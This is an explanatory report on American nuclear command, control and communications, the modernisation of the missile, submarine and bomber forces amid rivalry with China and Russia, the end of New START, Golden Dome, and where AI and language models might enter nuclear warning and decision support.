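# American nuclear modernisation, great power competition and AI in nuclear command

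## How does the United States decide on and carry out a nuclear strike?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which an American President would learn of a nuclear attack, decide on a response and send orders to the forces. Much of it dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing many of its parts, along with the missiles, submarines and bombers it serves. Meanwhile, China is expanding its arsenal and Russia is fielding new weapons, part of a long rivalry known in American policy as great power competition. United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces and oversees NC3, also plans to bring AI into the system. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that the purpose was "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays,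 2026) sets this statement beside the system's history. How much the use of AI matters depends on which jobs the software takes over and how many minutes people have to check its output.

### The forces

Since the early 1960s the United States has spread its long-range nuclear weapons across three kinds of force, known as the triad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces traces this largely to rivalry among the military services, each of which wanted a share of the arsenal. Officials argued only later that the strengths of each force make up for the weaknesses of the others. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all endorsed that argument.

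The land-based leg consists of 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each with a single warhead, in silos attached to bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. They can launch very soon after an order, and air defences cannot stop them, but an enemy knows where every silo is. The 14 Ohio-class submarines hide at sea, which makes them the most survivable leg and the core of American second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. However, headquarters finds it harder to reach them. Twelve operational boats accounted for about 1,000 warheads under New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces until it expired on February 5, 2026. The 20 B-2 and 74 B-52H bombers, which also fly conventional missions, are the slowest leg. A President can move them in plain view as a signal during a crisis, and unlike missiles,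 they can be recalled after launch.

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the military stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, about 1,770 of them on deployed forces. Most of the others are in storage and could be loaded if a President wanted a larger force.

### What the command system has to do

NC3 is less a single network than an accumulation. By some estimates it contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. The Defense Department's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of nuclear policy, gives them five essential functions:

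1. Detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out what it is, where it came from and where it is going.
2. Adaptive nuclear planning, or changing strike plans and building new ones as a crisis develops.
3. Decision-making conferencing, which puts the President in touch with commanders and advisers.
4. Receiving and executing the President's orders.
5. Managing and directing the forces, including whatever survives an attack.

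The Pentagon's own handbook divides the work a little differently, into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management, as reproduced in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Situation monitoring is broader than warning of an attack, since it includes monitoring friendly forces, emerging nuclear powers and open sources. The 2022 wording remains the natural reference point because the Trump administration decided against a full interagency review of its own (*U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

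All five functions must meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use (positive control) and never work without that order (negative control). Officers call this the "always/never" rule, and its two halves are in tension. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles if the control centres on the ground are lost, which helps with "always" but adds another route to guard against unauthorised launch. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, help with "never". Hays notes that designers meant these locks to slow the process down and give people a last chance to intervene. Engineers who add AI to save time could therefore remove a deliberate delay.

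### Who decides

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. This "sole authority" rests on policy tradition and on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces its first written form to NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The Defense Department reaffirmed the principle in 2024.

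Neither the President's advisers nor Congress can veto a launch order. The Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority cites a 2021 memorandum in which General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. By statute, the Secretary of Defense is in the chain of command unless the President directs otherwise. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), this exception is why the launch procedure skips the secretary.

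Accounts differ on how much resistance an unwise order would meet. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017), the President need only call the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre, and "no other official need be involved". But Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that if a President called unexpectedly, officers would ask why, bring in senior advisers and refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

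Kehler's safeguard is real, but it depends on senior officers having time to question an order, and they would have very little during a suspected attack. Further down the chain of command, launch crews in their bunkers receive no explanation of an order and presume it is lawful.

### A suspected attack, step by step

Planning for a nuclear strike begins years in advance. A President issues or inherits written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. This process produces a set of ready-made strike options, which STRATCOM keeps current. If Russia dismantled some of its silos, for instance, planners would take them off the target list.

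Suppose Russia fires a large number of missiles. Infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to STRATCOM in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado Springs. Warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. If confidence is high, and especially if the two countries are already in a crisis, the President could hear of the attack within minutes of the launch.

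Radars are the next to detect the missile. The five large radars in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts have a range of about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They track objects in flight and help analysts estimate where those objects will land. They also provide the second source for dual phenomenology, the rule that a warning should rest on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", in the official phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same reading in the other. The Pentagon put the two-source rule into guidance after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

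The rule governs how officers assess a warning, but it does not bind the President, who could order a launch on satellite data alone, before the radars detect anything. Hays points out that the United States has shut down the radars that faced south from Texas and Georgia, which leaves a gap in coverage against missiles from that direction. Agreement between two sensors is also not proof. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear strategy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a warning can merit very high confidence but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty". Neither kind of sensor can distinguish a nuclear from a conventional warhead on a missile that can carry either.

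While the data arrive, officers hold a series of secure conference calls. In Hays's description, participants first assess the warning, then move to a missile attack conference as evidence of a launch strengthens, and finally to a conference to oversee the sending of orders. In Knight-Boyle's account, participants use an emergency conference to work out what is happening, and a formal "nuclear decision conference" begins once the President wants to discuss strike options. Normally each rank brings in the next, but in a massive surprise attack the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the President immediately. The President might take the call in the bunker under the White House, aboard Air Force One or in a car, and some of the advisers who should be on the call might be unreachable.

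A military aide stays close to the President at all times with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and the "black book" of prepared strikes. Planners shortened the book after President Carter complained that the original was too dense for a quick decision. The President can pick one of these strikes, wait, or ask for something else. STRATCOM can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a new plan involving hundreds would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers would still have to review it.

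To give an order, the President reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which proves that the caller is the President. The card contains no launch codes, contrary to common belief. Officers at the Pentagon then convert the order into an emergency action message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It identifies the chosen plan and the launch time, and contains the codes that crews need. The officers could send it within about a minute. The message travels by several paths at once, including satellites and aircraft that transmit very-low-frequency radio signals, which can reach submarines under water.

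Crews check the codes in the message against codes sealed in a safe, and no one can complete a launch alone. In the missile fields, the two officers in each crew must turn their keys together, which guards against a rogue officer. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five such crews, and the "votes" of two are enough, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three crews refused. The designers favoured "always" in setting this low threshold, which allows a launch when some crews are dead, cut off or unwilling. A submarine launch requires four people.

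All of this has to happen before the incoming missiles land. An ICBM from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to shore may take only half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a 30-minute flight, the first ten minutes are spent waiting for radar. Sending the order takes about one minute, and American ICBMs need at least two more to launch after receiving it. The remaining time, minus a margin for delay, is for conferences, briefings and the decision, and analysts estimate that the President would have under ten minutes of it. A 15-minute flight would eliminate most of the President's time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

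### Firing before impact, or waiting

Launch under attack means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The alternative is to ride out the attack, see what has happened and retaliate with whatever survives.

Writers use these labels inconsistently. Blair calls firing before impact "launch on warning", while Hays calls it "Launch on Tactical Warning". Hays uses "Launch Under Attack" for a response that follows the first nuclear explosions, and "Ride Out" for waiting until the enemy's strike is over. Hays adds that American plans contain elements of all three and that Washington deliberately leaves its preference unclear so that no adversary can plan around it.

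The pressure to fire early comes mainly from the missiles in silos, which may be destroyed if they are not launched. Bombers can take off, and submarines at sea should survive. Knight-Boyle quotes a book in which William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that American policy is built to push a President towards launch under attack. Critics of the option add that a President who acted quickly on a false warning would start the war that the weapons exist to prevent, and that giving up prompt launch would allow time for better information.

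Defenders reply that the option does not oblige a President to use it. They argue that a President can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack, while an enemy has to plan for both a fast response and a slow one. Submarines make waiting possible, because a President who holds fire would not lose every weapon. But submarines are no use without an order, and the Congressional Research Service regards damage to the command system as a stronger reason for haste than the loss of weapons. The military therefore keeps airborne command posts ready to take over from the Pentagon and Omaha. The better these backups work, the less reason a President has to decide in ten minutes. Nobody knows how a President would act on an uncertain report with so little time.

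The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A President who chose to do so would follow much the same procedure, but without the time pressure of an incoming attack.

### Three routes to nuclear use

Escalation is deliberate when a government decides that using nuclear weapons, or moving closer to using them, serves its purposes. It is accidental when it results from error, malfunction or unauthorised action, such as a faulty sensor or an officer who acts without orders. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but misjudges the effect on the other side.

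Inadvertent escalation is the hardest of these to prevent with locks and codes, because everyone involved may be following instructions. A common worry is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, networks or bases. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) warn in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that entanglement makes an adversary's moves hard to interpret in a crisis. For example, the military certified the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites to carry nuclear orders, but most of their traffic is conventional. An enemy might attack them to disrupt a conventional battle, and Washington might mistake the attack for an attempt to cut the President off from the nuclear forces.

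The categories overlap when a President orders a strike because of a false warning, such as one caused by a computer fault. The order is deliberate and the codes are genuine, but the case counts as accidental escalation because the cause is an error. The safeguards on the weapons would not prevent such a strike. Knight-Boyle judges a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely, but finds the system much more vulnerable to an order based on a mistake. AI used for warning or advice would affect the risk of a mistaken order.

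### Rules, classifiers and language models

The United States has used machines to help warn of attack since the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air defence system against Soviet bombers, used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that directed fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, as Cortino and Murphy describe. By 1957 the Soviet Union had developed an ICBM, which the early radar chain across the Arctic could not detect, so the Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Infrared satellites followed in the 1970s.

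SAGE was rule-based automation, in which programmers specify in advance what the computer should do with each kind of input. The same input always gives the same result, and engineers can inspect the rules and test them one by one. Such software goes wrong when a component fails, when someone enters the wrong data, or when something happens that its programmers did not foresee.

Machine learning replaces the written rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. A classifier might take radar and infrared data and return a label, "warhead" or "decoy", with a score for how well the data fit. Saltini and colleagues expect strategic warning to use AI in roughly this way, to combine readings from many sensors and reduce false positives. There has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train the classifier on test flights, space launches and simulations, and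 the score means little for an event unlike any of them.

Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets them generate text. They can summarise intelligence reports, compare courses of action or draft recommendations, so they are candidates for decision support, meaning software that summarises, predicts or recommends for a person who decides. They can also state falsehoods fluently, and a small change in a question's wording may change the answer. Cleared researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories test OpenAI's models under an arrangement with the company, but this research use does not by itself put a language model into the warning system.

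These differences matter for safety because the military certifies the core parts of NC3 before relying on them. Hays describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Engineers can meet that standard more easily with a fixed set of rules than with a classifier, and more easily with a classifier than with a program that generates a new answer each time. General Cotton's 2025 statement used the single label "AI/ML", so it is unclear which of these technologies STRATCOM had in mind.

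## Why is the United States rebuilding its strategic forces now?

Most of the American arsenal would need replacing even if China and Russia had built nothing new. The Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles on alert in 1970, the oldest Ohio-class submarine that still carries ballistic missiles joined the fleet in 1984, and Boeing built the last B-52H in 1962. In 2010, when China had only a few hundred warheads, President Obama backed a programme to modernise these forces while seeking the Senate's consent to New START. The military is replacing much of the command system at the same time, also because of its age.

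Because of rivalry with China and Russia, successive governments have since added to their plans a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, which has no such weapon today, and a national missile defence called Golden Dome. They have also proposed buying more submarines and bombers than planned and prepared to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. Officials tend to cite this rivalry to justify the whole effort, although the largest programmes began as replacements for old equipment.

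### Replacing what has worn out

The land-based missile programme has strayed furthest from its plan. Northrop Grumman is developing the LGM-35A Sentinel to replace Minuteman III, and the Air Force first expected it to enter service in 2029. In January 2024 its projected cost passed a limit in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a law that makes the Pentagon either justify or cancel a programme after severe cost growth. The projection was then about $160 billion, well over twice the original estimate, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). When the Pentagon finished its review that July, it estimated the cost at $140.9 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. William LaPlante, then the head of acquisition, ruled that the missile was essential. But he withdrew its Milestone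 B approval, the 2020 decision that had allowed full engineering development, and told the Air Force to restructure the programme.

Most of the Sentinel missile programme's problems are with its ground infrastructure. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, explains that the Air Force had hoped to reuse Minuteman's infrastructure but found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig new silos instead. It plans 450, one for each existing silo, although only 400 Minuteman missiles are on alert, and up to 120 could be on land it does not yet own. Scanlon (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, reports that more than 600 facilities across five states need replacing, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has warned about late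 software and the risks of keeping Minuteman in service for longer.

The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) set out a new timetable in February, with a fresh Milestone B decision by the end of the year, a first test launch in 2027 and an initial capability in the early 2030s. Crews have taken the first Minuteman silo out of service and broken ground on a prototype of the new silo design in Utah. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the programme finished assembling an inert missile upright in September.

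On December 5, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that the milestone decision was close but still pending. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, had promised a new cost estimate by the summer, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were not ready when Air Force leaders later described their design changes. The $140.9 billion estimate predates the decision to dig 450 new silos, so the cost of the present plan is not publicly known.

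The Navy plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class submarines with 12 Columbia-class boats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). It at one point expected the first boat in March 2029, 17 months late, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy foresees additional delays in the Columbia Class programme*. ExchangeMonitor's *Acceleration plan pulls first Columbia sub delivery back to 2028, 65% complete* (2026) now describes the boat as back on schedule, and an admiral said in April that it should arrive by the end of 2028, but that is still more than a year after the original date. The STRATCOM commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told senators that the Navy plans to cover the gap by keeping some Ohios in service longer, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. The projected cost of building all 12 Columbias has risen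 in two years from $126.4 billion to $146.4 billion, according to Liang's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (2026).

The B-21 Raider bomber programme is going better. Military Times' *B-21 Raiders set to be on the ramp at Ellsworth* (2026) reports that the first operational aircraft should reach their base in South Dakota in 2027, as planned, and that production capacity has grown by a quarter. The B-21 will replace the B-2 and the B-1B, which no longer carries nuclear weapons, while the B-52H will stay in service with new equipment. Both the B-21 and the B-52H will carry the Long-Range Standoff weapon (LRSO), a nuclear cruise missile that crews can launch from far outside an enemy's air defences. The LRSO replaces a missile from the early 1980s and is now entering full-scale production. Liang puts its purchase cost at $11.8 billion, up from $9.8 billion two years ago.

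Old age is a good reason to replace these systems, but how many the country needs depends partly on great power competition. The Air Force requires at least 100 B-21s. Current and former nuclear commanders have asked for 145 or more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Announces B-21 Production Deal, 2027 Entry into Service*, and the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific has asked for 200. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told Congress in April that the Navy might buy three more Columbias and that the Air Force would buy more LRSOs.

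The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) gives the latest official total, an estimated $946 billion over the decade, or about $95 billion a year, to operate and replace the forces. This includes $817 billion for the plans as the government described them and a $129 billion allowance for the cost growth usual in such programmes, as ExchangeMonitor's *CBO report looks at escalating costs of U.S. nuclear forces* (2025) explains. The total is 25 per cent higher than the office's 2023 estimate, though the two cover different ten-year periods. It is probably too low, because the office worked from a budget request of March 2024 and, as Landay reported for Reuters, left out Sentinel's 81 per cent overrun. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Pentagon has requested $71.4 billion for nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, 15 per cent more than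 it requested a year earlier.

### From one rival to two

Great power competition became official doctrine in January 2018, when the first Trump administration's National Defense Strategy put rivalry between states ahead of terrorism as the main concern of American security policy. A Nuclear Posture Review released within weeks called for more low-yield weapons, which have a smaller explosive force. The review argued, in a passage quoted in CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, that these weapons would "raise the nuclear threshold" by convincing an enemy that a small nuclear strike would gain nothing.

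That review led to the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. It is the clearest case of a weapon that the need to replace ageing systems cannot explain, since the Navy had retired its previous nuclear cruise missile in the early 2010s. The Biden administration tried to cancel the new missile, but Congress then required it by law. The Navy plans to field it by 2032 and expects to request another $6.1 billion for research and development through fiscal year 2031.

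The Biden administration kept to the same course on most other points. Its 2022 defence strategy called China the "pacing challenge" and Russia an "acute threat", and it continued every major replacement programme. However, it hoped to declare one day that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* contrasts this goal with Trump's policy. The second Trump administration published its own defence strategy on January 23, 2026, after reported internal debates about China during trade negotiations, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. The strategy promises to "modernize and adapt our nuclear forces", but does not explicitly commit to protecting allies with them.

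*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, delivered to Congress in April 2026, gives the official reasoning that the United States will have to deter two nuclear peers, China and Russia, for the first time in its history. China is not yet a peer in numbers. The Pentagon's report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and forecast more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even 1,000 would be little more than a quarter of the about 3,700 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate for the United States.

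Russia has been a nuclear peer of the United States for decades. The Federation of American Scientists, an independent group, estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile. About 1,700 were deployed on strategic forces, another 1,100 were strategic warheads in storage, and nearly 1,500 were for shorter-range weapons. Neither Russia nor China publishes a full count, so outsiders estimate the totals by combining satellite pictures of silos and bases with assumptions about how many warheads each missile carries.

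Missile numbers are also expected to grow. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, forecast that China would go from 400 ICBMs to 700 by 2035, and Russia from 350 to 400. China is also practising with its forces in new ways. On July 6, 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile eastward over the Pacific, and the United States and 40 other countries responded by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of such tests, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

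### After New START

Until February 5, 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The usual estimate of 1,770 deployed American warheads is higher because it includes bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover, and because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty also required the two governments to exchange data twice a year and notify each other when they moved or converted weapons, and it allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

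Much of the verification under New START had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, but the two governments reached no agreement before the treaty expired. Its expiry removed the legal limits, and restoring inspections would now require a new treaty. Estimates of Russian forces will probably become less reliable the longer the two countries go without inspections, which encourages planners on each side to assume the worst about the other.

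The ceiling matters because both countries can exceed it without building new missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say* reports that each Minuteman III has room for two more warheads, and Correll says the President would decide whether to add them. Congress has paid for the Navy to reopen missile tubes it had disabled on the Ohio submarines to comply with the treaty, and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on Minuteman. Russia could do much the same with its stored warheads.

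Diplomacy has lagged behind these developments. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "reckless and irresponsible" for the two largest nuclear powers not to talk. Two weeks later the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* quoted a foreign ministry official as saying that the two countries had no contact on nuclear arms control. The official blamed American sanctions and American support for Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia.

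### Colby's limited options

The Pentagon is also rethinking what the weapons are for, in a "nuclear strategy review" under Elbridge Colby, the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy. It does not intend to publish the review, but Colby previewed it on August 5, 2026 at STRATCOM's annual symposium in Omaha. His speech was not broadcast, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) drew on a recording. Colby was less worried about a massive attack on the United States than about a regional war that begins with conventional weapons, leads to local nuclear use and escalates from there. He wanted the President to have "rational nuclear options" then, meaning limited strikes that might end the fighting without "getting us into an inexorable spiral".

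Colby's reasoning starts from credibility. If an enemy uses one small nuclear weapon against American forces and the President can only do nothing or order an enormous strike, the enemy may bet that the President will do nothing. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) quotes Colby as saying that political leaders would probably refuse a response whose costs were out of proportion to the dispute. Colby added that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". That comes close to conceding that the United States cannot escape Chinese retaliation, which American governments have traditionally declined to admit.

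The concession affects the size of the arsenal. According to NBC News, the draft strategy plays down damage limitation, the long-standing requirement that American forces be able to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can reach the United States. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that by putting regional weapons first, the administration seems to have decided, at least for now, against trying to stay ahead of both Russia and China. Some Republicans in Congress want to stay ahead of both, arguing that threats of limited nuclear use work only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation.

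It is unclear whether the review will lead to new weapons. Liang reads Colby's remarks as pointing to more types of tactical weapon, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields than strategic ones. The Senate's draft defence bill would also authorise new air- and ground-launched missiles. However, Kadlec had told Congress that work on regional options would focus on "using the existing stockpile and existing platforms", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Neither Colby nor Correll said whether the United States would use such weapons first, but they confirmed that its declared policy, which allows first use in extreme circumstances, would not change. In 2022, before he returned to government, Colby recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes in a war over Taiwan.

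Critics doubt that a nuclear war would stay limited. The Arms Control Association describes the approach as cheaper deterrence "at greater risk of uncontrolled escalation". Escalation is a risk partly because the Navy's low-yield warhead, the W76-2, flies on the same Trident missile as its much larger ones, so Russian or Chinese officers who detected a launch could not tell which was coming. Correll said he wanted a variety of launchers partly because they create "ambiguity" about what American forces have in a region. Ambiguity may well deter an enemy from attacking, but it also makes a conventional missile easier to mistake for a nuclear one, which is how inadvertent escalation starts. A longer list of options also gives the President and the planners more to compare in the same few minutes, which makes software that compares options for them more appealing.

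### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile defence in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. Existing interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome is also meant to stop attacks by Russia and China. The plan includes satellites to track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, more interceptors on the ground, and interceptors in orbit.

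The orbiting interceptors are the newest and most expensive element. The Pentagon wants some of them to hit a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engines are burning brightly and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. An interceptor has to be close by to do this, but a satellite in low orbit passes over any given launch site for only a small part of each day. The military would therefore need a great many interceptors in orbit for every missile it hoped to stop at once, and an enemy could respond by firing more missiles from the same place.

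That geometry helps explain the range of cost estimates. Trump announced a price of $175 billion in May 2025. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop only one or two ICBMs. Liang reports that the Pentagon requested $85.8 billion for missile defence as a whole for fiscal year 2027, including $17.9 billion for a special Golden Dome fund. Part of the $85.8 billion would replace interceptors that American forces fired in the war with Iran.

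Twelve companies are competing to build the orbiting interceptors. By August, all of them had passed a first milestone that included ground tests of their propulsion, and flight tests should follow in 2027 and 2028. The money is less certain, because almost all of the Golden Dome fund depends on a separate budget bill that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January.

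In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of preparing to fight in space and of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Offence and defence are linked because a shield that would fail against a full Russian or Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so both governments fear for their ability to retaliate. Supporters of Golden Dome reply that the two countries were enlarging or renewing their arsenals long before Trump's order, and that even an imperfect defence makes a small, coercive strike less attractive.

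The objection has some historical support. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted such defences since 1972. In March 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a manoeuvring glide vehicle, and presented them as Russia's response. He had reasons to exaggerate the American threat, but Russia did spend years and a great deal of money on weapons designed to evade missile defences.

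### Does a second peer require more weapons?

In 2023, a bipartisan commission that Congress had set up to study the country's strategic posture made the best-known case for a larger force. It judged the existing replacement plans "necessary, but not sufficient", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The case rests on two arguments. The first is that American plans aim at enemy nuclear forces, so each missile silo that China fills adds a target. The second is that if the United States used much of its arsenal in a war with Russia or China, the other might see a chance to act. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants the possibility of "concurrent or cascading conflicts" to shape the size of the force.

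Opponents answer that Russia and China would respond in kind, leaving all three countries with more weapons and no more security. They also argue that if second-strike capability is enough to deter, the submarines at sea already provide it against both countries, however many silos China builds.

The disagreement is largely about damage limitation. If American forces must be able to destroy most of Russia's and China's nuclear forces, the number required rises with every missile those countries add, and they have good reason to add more. A second peer makes much less difference if American forces only need to be able to retaliate, although planners would still want a reserve in case of a second war. Colby's review, if NBC's account of it is right, leans towards requiring only the ability to retaliate, which weakens his own department's case for a bigger strategic force. Neither he nor Correll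 said in Omaha whether that force would grow.

The evidence for an arms race is uneven. China began rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal while New START held American deployments steady, so an increase in deployed American warheads cannot have caused the expansion. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons may have contributed, and Chinese officials have complained about both for years, but China has never explained its decision. The American reaction to China is easier to trace, because officials cite China's new missiles when they ask for more submarines and bombers. On this evidence, replacing old submarines does little to provoke other countries, and the arms-race argument applies mainly to Golden Dome and to increases in the number of weapons.

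Those increases would also come slowly. The first Columbia submarine is late, the Sentinel missile has not yet flown, and additional submarines or bombers would be built only after the many already planned. For the next several years, the only quick way to enlarge the deployed force is to put stored warheads on existing missiles. Most would go on submarines, but any added to Minuteman missiles would put more of the arsenal in silos and increase the pressure on a President to launch under attack.

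## Where could AI enter the new command system, and where is it used already?

Replacing the command system costs much less than replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers, but it creates more openings for AI. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects modernising command, control, communications and early warning to cost $79 billion between 2025 and 2034, against $309 billion for delivery systems and the weapons they carry. Operating costs bring the command total to $154 billion, the figure given by Breaking Defense (2025) and the Congressional Research Service. This is the latest official estimate for NC3, but it is probably too low, because it rests on the same March 2024 budget request as the total for all nuclear forces and the $79 billion includes no allowance for cost growth. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office pointed to possible delays and overruns in some of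 the programmes.

### New satellites, aircraft and links

Four replacements account for much of the work. The Congressional Research Service lists what the Pentagon requested for them for fiscal year 2026:

| Job | In service now | Replacement | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches from space | Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), then larger networks in lower orbits | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion expected from a separate law |
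| Protected satellite communications | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | $1.3 billion |
| Airborne command post for the President | E-4B | E-4C | $1.8 billion |
| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | $1.2 billion |

Many older parts of NC3 use analogue electronics, and the military is only now replacing them with digital equipment. Machine learning needs digital data and computers, so each replacement lets engineers add software that they could not have added before. Digital equipment is also more exposed to some kinds of cyberattack, and Hays warns that malware and false signals could get in where old and new components meet.

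The warning satellites are also becoming more numerous. SBIRS, whose deployment began in 2011, depends on a few large satellites that General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, called "big, fat, juicy targets". Next-Gen OPIR is also a small group, but Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space acquisition, described it to Congress in 2024 as a "bridge" to a network of many satellites in low and medium orbits. An enemy would find it harder to blind such a network by destroying a few satellites. However, each low satellite covers only a small part of the Earth and passes over it quickly, so ground computers have to track a missile from one satellite to the next and combine many partial views. The Space Force is rebuilding the ground system for its new warning satellites, partly to combine data better.

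The military has certified SBIRS for nuclear use, but it is fielding newer satellites faster than it can work out how to certify them. According to Hays, a report from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the President, but it is unclear how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from the newer networks. If a program merged the two kinds of data, its developers would have to decide how to weigh them, a question that nuclear policy has left open.

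The new communications satellites should make it easier to add AI later, because they have a modular design and use open standards. The Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two in July 2025.

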